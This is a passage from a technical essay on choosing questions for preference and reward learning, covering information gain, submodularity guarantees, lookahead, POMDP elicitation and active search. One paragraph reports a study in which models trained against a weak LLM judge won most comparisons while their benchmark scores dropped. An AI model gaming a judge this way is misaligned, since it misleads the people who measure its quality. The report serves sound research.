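This is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal. The study did not include random questions, so it does not measure how much people gain from active selection compared with random selection.

Bıyık and colleagues also claimed a guarantee for information gain, in the same form as the one for volume removal. They derived it from the submodularity of mutual information over sets, which supports a comparison with the best fixed questionnaire but not with the best policy. The group later corrected this in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), which states that information gain has no such guarantee because it is not adaptive submodular. The paper adds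 that the theorem about volume gives little information about how well the robot learns.

Both papers keep a second theorem with the same gap. It gives every question a cost in bits and claims that stopping is optimal exactly when no question's gain exceeds its cost. The proof again uses submodularity over sets. In the earlier example with 1,000 clubs, no question was worth more than 0.087 bits at the start, so at a cost of 0.1 bits each the rule would ask nothing. But an assistant could ask about one membership and, in the 1% of cases where the answer is yes, go on to 1,000 questions worth 1 bit each. The expected profit is

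0.081 − 0.1 + 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.9 ≈ 9 bits.

The stopping rule is still a sensible way to avoid bothering people with questions of little value. But it can stop too early when a rare answer would lead to a series of valuable questions.

### Learning the weights or learning the behaviour

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally important. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* describes three situations in which this wastes questions. Many weights may lead to the same best behaviour, some weights may matter for only a few behaviours, and the robot may work in different surroundings from those where it asked its questions.

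For the first situation, Wilde and colleagues proposed a rule that compares pairs of candidate reward functions. For each pair, the system finds the best behaviour under each candidate and calculates the regret, the reward a person would lose if the robot acted on the wrong one. It then shows the person the two behaviours from the pair whose regret, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, is largest. This finds the best behaviour faster than choosing queries by information gain, but the system must compute the optimal behaviour for every candidate.

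The 2024 paper lets the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave. The score of a query Q is the expected similarity between two draws from the posterior after the answer, which works out as

Σ E[P(y | Q, w) × P(y | Q, w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(y | Q, w)],

where the sum is over the possible answers y and the averages are over the current posterior. The program can therefore use one set of samples to score every candidate query.

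The paper tests this rule with three kinds of similarity. The first measures whether two reward functions predict the same choices. The second, EPIC, ignores changes to a reward function that cannot affect the optimal behaviour. The third compares how likely people would be to choose each behaviour from a list. All the answers were simulated, and about 95% agreed with the true reward function.

| Task | Where the system asked | Where it used the result |
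|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Options with 15 features | Options in which ten features were distributed differently |
| Feeding a patient | A Sawyer robot arm | A Jaco robot arm |
| Judging comments | A Reddit forum for veterinary questions | A Reddit forum for philosophy |

Information gain did worse than the behaviour-based rules in all three tasks, but only those rules used examples from the setting where the result would be used. The tests show the combined benefit of a better target and more knowledge about it. In the Reddit task, the rule that predicted choices eventually beat the rule based on choice probabilities, even on the measure the second rule was meant to improve. The paper suggests that greedy selection may be the reason, since the best next step towards a goal may not be part of the best series of steps.

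Greedy selection is guaranteed to be near-optimal for these objectives if they are adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. The paper notes that the usual scores in reward learning are not adaptive submodular, and does not prove that its own three are. Adaptive submodularity fails in a simple case. Let f be 1 if two reward functions lead to the same decision and 0 otherwise. The expected similarity is then Σ P_i², where P_i is the probability of decision i, and maximizing it is the EffECXtive rule. In the couple's booking, this rule assigns no value to the question about Priya's taste, although that question becomes useful once the assistant knows Tom's.

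A designer who wants a guarantee as well as a behavioural target can group reward functions that lead to the same decision and use EC2, whose objective is adaptive submodular. The list of realizations must be short enough to store, which excludes most systems with many noisy questions.

### Searching a continuous space of questions

A drive is a series of continuous steering and acceleration values, so the number of possible comparisons is infinite. Sadigh and colleagues constructed their comparisons from this continuous space. Bıyık and Sadigh's sequential version does the same with a quasi-Newton method, which finds a local maximum of the score. Golovin and Krause's theorem still applies to imperfect choices if their benefit is always within a known factor of the best, but a local search doesn't guarantee such a factor.

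The usual alternative is a list of 500,000 random comparisons. The theorem can then apply, but only relative to the best policy that uses the same list. The list can miss good comparisons if they are rare. If one comparison in 10,000 is close to the best, the list will contain about 50 of them, but if only one in a million is, there is a 61% chance that the list will contain none. A random list is also very unlikely to include a comparison between two identical options, so here the approximation keeps volume removal from choosing the question it scores highest.

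### A wrong model of the person

Suppose people answer correctly 80% of the time, while the system's model assumes 90%. For a correct answer, the model's probability is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times the true one, and for a mistake it is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 times. If there are 20 questions to choose from, the model's probability for a complete list of answers can be anywhere from 0.5^20 to 1.125^20 times the true probability. The factor α in Golovin and Krause's condition for a wrong prior is the ratio of these extremes:

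2.25^20 ≈ 11 million.

With equal budgets, the guarantee falls from 63% to about 0.00001%, and restoring the original guarantee would take 11 million times as many questions. A bound this low is too weak to be useful, but it does not mean that greedy selection performs badly.

For example, suppose the assistant asks repeatedly about each of the passenger's three tastes, with an independent chance of error each time, until its model gives one answer a probability of at least 95%. With the wrong model, it stops when one answer leads by two, whereas it would wait for a lead of three with the right model.

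| | Model assumes 90% | Model assumes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.8 | 14.5 |
| Chance that all three tastes are right | 83% | 95% |
| Chance according to the model | 96% | 95% |

The assistant chooses sensible questions under either model. But it stops asking too soon and is overconfident, which matters if it then acts without checking.

Other errors in the model can change which questions the system selects. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite, volume removal selects a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. Information gain avoids this question only because its noise model makes close options hard to compare. If the model gave every comparison a 10% error rate, the same question would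 seem to provide 0.53 bits, the most that any question could. One remedy in the 2019 paper is to treat the person's noise level, or the smallest difference they notice, as another unknown and learn it along with the weights.

The usual update also assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the current question. A person who is tired, or who favours whichever option comes first, violates this assumption. Suppose a passenger picks the first option 30% of the time without thinking and otherwise answers correctly. If the morning train always comes first, a passenger who prefers mornings will never make an error, while one who prefers evenings will make an error 30% of the time. Showing the trains in random order gives both passengers an error rate of 15%, which the noise model can handle. Random ordering does not correct for a mood that lasts the whole session.

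Changing tastes are a particular problem for active selection. After four "morning" answers, the odds that the passenger prefers mornings are 6,561 to 1 under a model that assumes 90% accuracy, and the model's expected gain from asking again is only 0.0004 bits. A greedy assistant will therefore ask about something else and may never detect that the passenger has changed jobs and now travels in the evening. An assistant that asks at random will eventually return to the subject. Bıyık and colleagues' user study limited such changes by asking people to rank the features beforehand, so that they would answer consistently. The group lists a separate method by Basu and colleagues for reward functions that change over time.

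The true preference may also lie outside the model. Suppose the passenger likes the scenic route in the morning and the fast one in the evening, but the model adds up separate scores for time of day and route. If the assistant happens to ask only about morning journeys, it will become almost certain that the passenger likes scenery and will book the wrong train in the evening. More questions about morning journeys will make it more confident. A noisy model gives some probability to every possible list of answers, so the condition for a wrong prior still holds formally, but with a useless factor.

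The 2020 paper has a similar weak point. It forms the prior from demonstrations before the robot asks any questions, and assumes that people demonstrate roughly what they want. But the paper cites a finding by Basu and co-authors that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. For such people, the robot would start with a prior that favours the wrong weights and would need comparisons to correct it.

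### Active selection against random selection

Without a theorem, the case for active selection depends on experiments, and random selection is the natural baseline. Two studies from 2026 compared active and random selection of training data for language models, with different results. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model towards the preferred response in each pair without a separate reward model.

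In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two responses, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers then used these pairs to fine-tune a model with eight billion parameters and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows each model's gain over the starting model, measured by the average of four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and by the RewardBench 2 score for the reward model.

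| Rule | Pair it picks | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two responses that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A probable winner and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | A response that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
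| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, where a system learns about its options by comparing two at a time. All three did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. For the reward model, InfoMax scored 0.019 higher than random selection, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant.

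The researchers' own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to select pairs with large differences in quality. The fine-tuned model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset collected without active selection.

When a pair has a large gap, the system can often predict which response the judge will prefer. If it is 95% sure, the judge's choice can provide at most 0.29 bits, so a rule that maximizes information would tend to skip the pair. Yet these pairs improved the language model most. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a clear difference gives a cleaner training signal than a choice between two good responses. Reducing uncertainty about the reward was therefore the wrong goal for fine-tuning, just as reducing uncertainty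 about the weights can be for a robot.

The advantage also depends on the training method. When IPO or SimPO replaced DPO, random selection did much better, though only with large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best methods and needed less data.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The model generated new responses throughout training, and a selection rule chose which pairs of responses a judge would label. The active rule first picked the prompts about which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. The tests covered four models with up to seven billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a small reward model to models in the GPT-5 family.

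Active selection did not consistently improve the rate at which judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as with random selection. Active selection helped most clearly with Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes collapsed when the researchers trained it to be harmless. With two of the judges, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average score on general benchmarks by about 10 and 12 percentage points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left the score almost unchanged.

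With the weakest judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark scores fell by over ten points. These runs would have looked successful if the experiment had measured only the judge's preferences.

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested favours large differences between responses, and so do the rules that worked for Melikidze and colleagues. The results may differ because the pools of responses differed. Thirty models of different sizes produce answers of very unequal quality, so a rule can find pairs with large gaps. Several answers from one model are usually more alike, so a random pair may be almost as good as a selected one. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Oh and colleagues also tried only one active rule, and they leave open whether their result holds for much larger models.

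Both studies used models as judges, whose labels cost little. Labels from people cost more, so the comparisons saved can more easily justify a slow selection rule. On recorded human preferences, Zhao and Jun's greedy rule did beat random selection.

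## Looking more than one question ahead

Unlike the greedy rules so far, lookahead scores a question together with the best questions that could follow each of its answers. It can find plans that greedy selection misses, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of questions it looks ahead, and the result depends more on how well the system predicts a person's answers.

### A general question that decides the next one

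Suppose the assistant has to book either the 8:00 or the 11:00 train. It has time for two of these questions:

- whether the trip is for work or a holiday;
- which train the passenger prefers when travelling for work;
- which train the passenger prefers on holiday.

Each question has two equally likely answers, the answers are independent of each other, and the passenger never errs.

| Questions asked | Chance of booking the right train |
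|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Purpose of the trip | 50% |
| Work preference | 75% |
| Work preference, then either of the others | 75% |
| Purpose, then the preference that applies | 100% |

A greedy rule that maximizes the chance of booking the right train first asks about one of the two preferences. Neither of the remaining questions can then improve the chance on average, so the rule stops at 75% if there is any penalty for asking. The question about the trip's purpose has no immediate value, but its answer shows which preference matters. No fixed pair of questions does better than 75%, because the choice of second question has to depend on the first answer.

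### The recursion and its cost

Let V₀(ψ) be the value of the best decision the system can make with the answers in the partial realization ψ. With h questions left, the value of asking e next is

Q_h(e | ψ) = Σ P(y | e, ψ) × V_{h−1}(ψ ∪ {(e, y)}),

where the sum is over the possible answers y, and V_h(ψ) is the largest Q_h(e | ψ) over all questions e. In the train example, the question about purpose has Q₁ = 0.5 and Q₂ = 1, while each preference question has 0.75 for both.

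The optimal policy sets h to the number of questions left. An h-step lookahead policy uses a smaller h, and greedy selection is the case h = 1. The lookahead policy selects the question with the highest Q_h, receives the real answer, and repeats the calculation.

As Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) note in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, the cost is of order (2n)^h for n questions with two answers each. For 100 possible comparisons, this gives:

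| Depth | Evaluations | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 8 million | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 320 billion | 3.7 days |

A program can avoid some of this work because the order of the answers does not affect what the system knows. At depth three, there are only about 1.3 million different sets of answers, but this number also grows exponentially with depth.

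### Elicitation as a decision process with a hidden state

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) does not fix the number of questions in advance. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a decision-maker who acts repeatedly without seeing the true state of the world. Here, the hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The system can either ask a question, which has a cost, or make a decision, which ends the process. Its belief is a probability distribution P over utility functions, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every answer.

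The value of a belief, V(P), is the larger of two quantities. One is the expected utility of the best decision now. The other is the value of the best question q,

−c(q) + γ × Σ P(r | q) × V(P_r),

where c(q) is the cost of the question, r is a possible response, P_r is the belief after that response, and γ is a discount factor. The system stops when no question is worth its cost, even counting the questions that could follow.

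Boutilier gives an example in which a greedy system asks nothing. There are seven outcomes, the first six arranged in a circle. The person values two neighbouring outcomes in the circle at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person values highly. For each pair, one decision leads to either of its outcomes with equal probability. A seventh, safe decision always leads to the seventh outcome, which is worth about 0.75.

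Suppose the system asks about the first outcome and learns that the person values it highly. Two pairs remain. The decision for one of them is worth 0.95 if the system has guessed correctly and 0.5 if it has not, an average of 0.725. The safe option is worth 0.75, so the answer does not change the decision. No other single question would change it either, so the greedy rule takes the safe option immediately.

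A second question would separate the two pairs and raise the value to 0.95. With reliable answers, a good policy identifies the right pair in 2.67 questions on average. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, and without discounting, its net value is about 0.90.

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function. The program repeatedly picked a belief and a question, calculated the right-hand side of the recursion from its current approximations, and adjusted the function towards the result. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took about 3.3 hours on a 933 MHz computer. Choosing a question afterwards took a few hundredths of a second. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) also moves the planning computation into training done beforehand.

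### Maps to a hidden treasure

Short lookahead does not help when many answers are useless until the system has all of them. Golovin and Krause constructed such problems to show what can happen without adaptive submodularity.

Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places, each labeled with a ten-digit binary number. A map contains four such numbers, and their bitwise exclusive-or is the label of the treasure's location. With each pick, a searcher either reveals one of the map's 40 digits or digs in one place. A searcher who reads the whole map and then digs finds the treasure in 41 picks, while one who spends all 41 picks digging has a 4% chance of finding it.

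The greedy policy always digs, because a single digit of the map gives no information about the location. Reading three of the four numbers still leaves all 1,024 places equally likely. Learning one digit of the location takes four picks and halves the number of possible places. A lookahead policy has to plan at least nine picks ahead before reading the map is better than digging. At that depth, the recursion would need about 10^30 evaluations.

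A programmer who knew about the map could solve this problem easily, so Golovin and Krause added two complications. There are many maps, only one of which is true. Another group of items encodes a mathematical puzzle whose solution identifies the true map. The puzzle is to calculate the permanent of a large random matrix modulo a prime and take the last few binary digits of the result. Assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory, efficient algorithms can do barely better than guessing the answer.

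A policy with unlimited computing power reads the puzzle, solves it, reads the true map and always finds the treasure. An efficient algorithm with the same budget has to guess which maps to read. For any ε > 0, Golovin and Krause prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of order

n^(1−ε),

where n is the number of items. The ratio can therefore be nearly as large as the number of items. Giving the efficient algorithm β times the budget lowers this limit only by a factor of β. The objective is a plain sum of the treasures found, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the answers depend on each other.

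The theorem rules out a general method with a good guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect people's preferences to contain such puzzles. The train example also shows that some useful plans are only two questions long.

### Searching for rare items

Active search is the problem of finding as many members of a rare class as possible with a fixed number of queries. These targets might be effective drugs among many compounds, or products that a customer would like. Each query reveals whether one item is a target, which changes the probability that similar items are targets.

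Garnett and colleagues start with three items. The first two are either both targets, with probability ε, or both not. The third is a target with a higher probability δ, independently of the others. With two queries, greedy selection picks the third item first and finds ε + δ targets on average. Two-step lookahead starts with one of the linked items. If it is a target, the other is too, and if not, the policy tries the third item. The average is

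2ε + (1 − ε)δ.

With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, greedy selection finds 0.70 targets and lookahead finds 0.88.

A longer example shows why adding only one step can matter. Suppose the budget is 100 queries and there are two kinds of group, with 100 groups of each kind. The members of a group are either all targets or all not:

- pairs, where each pair consists of targets with probability 0.10;
- groups of 100, where each group consists of targets with probability 0.09.

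A policy that looks two steps ahead counts at most two targets from a large group, so it chooses the pairs and finds about 18 targets. A policy that looks three steps ahead also counts a possible third target, which leads it to choose the large groups. Once it finds a good group, it uses the rest of its budget there, and it finds about 90 targets on average.

Garnett and colleagues prove that for every pair of depths ℓ < m and every factor q, there is a problem on which m-step lookahead finds more than q times as many targets as ℓ-step lookahead. The proof uses problems in which the ℓ-step policy pursues groups of size ℓ instead of larger ones.

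Longer lookahead does not solve the problem in general either. In *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) prove that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal number of targets. They assume that a policy can use its probability model only to ask how likely an item is to be a target, given labels for fewer items than the budget allows. As in the treasure hunt, a small secret set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets, and a polynomial-time policy is very unlikely to learn anything about that set.

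### Planning for the whole budget at low cost

Jiang and colleagues also propose a cheap rule, efficient nonmyopic search or ENS, that takes the whole remaining budget into account. It pretends that the system will receive one more answer and then choose all its other queries at once. With r queries left, the program scores an item as follows:

1. Take the item's current probability of being a target.
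2. For each possible answer about the item, update the probabilities of all the others and add up the r − 1 largest.
3. Average these sums over the two answers and add the result to the probability from step 1.

In the example with pairs and large groups, an item from a large group scores 18.0 at the start and an item from a pair scores 10.1. ENS therefore searches the large groups, as three-step lookahead does, but without recursion. As the budget runs out, the second term shrinks and ENS becomes greedier. It matches the optimal policy exactly for the last two queries.

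The table shows the average number of targets found with 500 queries. In the citation data, the targets were papers from one machine learning conference. In the alloy data, they were alloys that can form metallic glass. The drug results average over 120 searches for active compounds, with two ways of describing each molecule.

| Data | Greedy | Two-step lookahead | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 141 | 155 | 189 |
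| Alloys | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Drugs, first description | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drugs, second description | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS found 22% more targets than two-step lookahead in the citation data, but only 2% to 6% more in the other three rows. In the alloy data, 90% of the greedy policy's queries already found a target, so no policy could have improved on it by much more than a tenth. Because ENS explores early, it was behind both greedy selection and two-step lookahead for the first 80 or so queries on the citation data, so it would be a poor choice for a search that might end without warning.

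Scoring all n items takes time of order n² log n. In the drug searches, Jiang and colleagues used bounds on the scores to discard about 93% of the items without scoring them fully. This reduced the time for each experiment from about a day to about an hour.

ENS accounts for what one answer reveals, but not for what several answers reveal together. It would never query the treasure map, because learning one digit leaves all the other probabilities unchanged.

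*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) extends the rule to laboratories that test many compounds at once. Scoring every possible batch would take far too long, so one version of the program builds the batch item by item. After adding an item, it assumes an answer for it, updates its probabilities accordingly, and picks the next item. If it always assumes that the item is not a target, it tends to choose items unlike those already in the batch.

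### Rollouts and batches

A rollout is another way to look far ahead without searching the whole tree. It simulates the rest of the conversation, using a simple base policy such as the greedy one to choose the later questions. For each candidate question, the program

1. draws a hypothesis from the posterior and simulates the person's answer;
2. updates the posterior as if the answer were real;
3. lets the base policy ask simulated questions until the budget runs out;
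4. records the value of the final decision.

It repeats these steps many times, averages the results for each candidate, and asks the person the question with the highest average. After the real answer, it starts again.

In the train example, a simulation that starts by asking the purpose of the trip then asks about the preference that applies, because greedy selection can measure the value of that question once the purpose is known. These simulations average 100%, compared with 75% for those that start with a preference, so the rollout correctly chooses to ask about the purpose first.

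With 100 comparisons, ten questions left and 100 simulations per candidate, rollouts take about 18 million evaluations, while a full search would take about 10^23. If the averages are exact, rollouts never do worse on average than the base policy, because the base policy's choice is always among the candidates. But they can miss plans that the base policy would not continue. In the treasure map example, a greedy base policy would go back to digging after learning the first digit, so the digit would appear worthless.

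BINOCULARS, which Jiang, Chai, González and Garnett published in 2020, replaces the tree with a batch. It finds a good set of questions to ask all at once, asks only one of them, and uses the answer to choose a new set. It can therefore find questions that are valuable only in combination. However, a batch cannot represent a plan in which the second question depends on the first answer. In the train example, all three pairs of questions give a 75% chance of the right train, so the method does not favor the pairs that include the purpose of the trip. ENS would choose correctly there, because it fixes the remaining questions only after the first answer.

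A system can also combine greedy selection with a limited search over groups. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (Baghi, 2026) describes a system that has some of its inputs, such as sensor readings, and can acquire others at a cost. It first estimates how many possible conclusions each source would rule out per unit of cost. It scores pairs only if no single source seems useful. With five sources, there are ten pairs, and choosing takes 1.3 milliseconds per case.

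This rule solves the earlier booking problem for Priya and Tom when the assistant can ask only about each person's taste. If the assistant can also ask whether both want windows, it asks that first, as it would under greedy information gain, and never scores the better pair of questions. Scoring pairs at every step would avoid this mistake with little extra computation when there are few sources.

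In a test on electrocardiograms, Baghi's system answered for 71.2% of patients and disagreed with the cardiologist on 7.4% of those. It used 48.8% of the cost of collecting every stage of the recording. These figures compare the system with collecting every stage, so they don't measure the benefit of scoring pairs.

### How lookahead can make things worse

Greedy selection predicts only one answer before receiving a real one. Lookahead bases its choice on a series of predicted answers, so errors in the model can compound. If each predicted probability is up to 10% too high, the predicted probability of a particular series of ten answers can be 2.6 times its true value.

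A long plan can also depend on an outcome whose probability the model overestimates. Suppose the large groups in the search example are good with probability 0.001, but the model still uses 0.09. The three-step policy keeps trying them and finds only about five targets. Two-step lookahead still finds about 18 because it never relied on the large groups.

Errors in the calculation cause similar problems. At each level, the recursion picks the question with the highest estimated value, which favours questions whose value the program has overestimated. For example, if 100 questions are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.13 too high on average. In practice, such errors frequently made Boutilier's system get stuck in loops or ask nonsensical questions. In some runs of the seven-outcome example,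 it kept asking about the same outcome after it had enough information to decide.

A good surrogate objective can avoid much of this. EC2 looks only one step ahead but handles the couple's booking correctly, and it has a guarantee that rollouts on an arbitrary objective lack.

But EC2 doesn't always find the best plan. In the example with the 8:00 and 11:00 trains, it divides the eight possible sets of answers into two classes, according to which train is right. Sixteen links of equal weight join the classes. A question about either preference cuts 13 of them on average, while the question about the trip's purpose cuts 12, so EC2 asks about a preference first. It then needs 2.5 questions on average, including the first, to identify the right train with certainty, while the best plan always needs two. Still, EC2 does not stop after one question, as the greedy rule that maximizes the chance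 of a correct booking does.

### When to pay for lookahead

The data-dependent bound can help a designer decide whether greedy selection leaves enough room for improvement to justify lookahead. It requires an adaptive submodular objective, such as the weight of the links that EC2 cuts. With r questions left, the test has three steps:

1. Add up the r largest current benefits, which gives the bound. The total weight of the remaining links is a second limit.
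2. Simulate the greedy policy for r questions and measure its average gain.
3. Subtract this gain from the smaller of the two limits in step 1. The difference is the most that any form of lookahead could add.

The designer should compare the difference with the weight of a single link. In the train example with two questions, the upper limit is all 16 links, and EC2 cuts 15.5 on average. The difference of half a link is only 3% of the total weight, but it means that one link remains half the time, and the assistant then has to guess between the two trains. It books the right one 75% of the time, compared with 100% for the best plan.

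If the difference is close to zero even by this standard, lookahead cannot help under the model. A large difference means only that lookahead might help, because the upper limit may be far above what any policy can achieve. In that case, the designer can test two-step lookahead or rollouts on simulated people.

Without an adaptive submodular objective, there is no such limit, but a program can check whether one answer ever makes another question more valuable. For 100 comparisons with two answers each, this takes 100 × 2 × 99 = 19,800 evaluations. In the train example, the check finds such a case immediately, because learning that the trip is for work doubles the benefit of asking about the work preference. The check can miss plans that need three or more questions, such as reading the treasure map.

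Some of the simulated people should give answers that do not follow the system's model. If lookahead is better only when the model is exactly right, greedy selection is safer.
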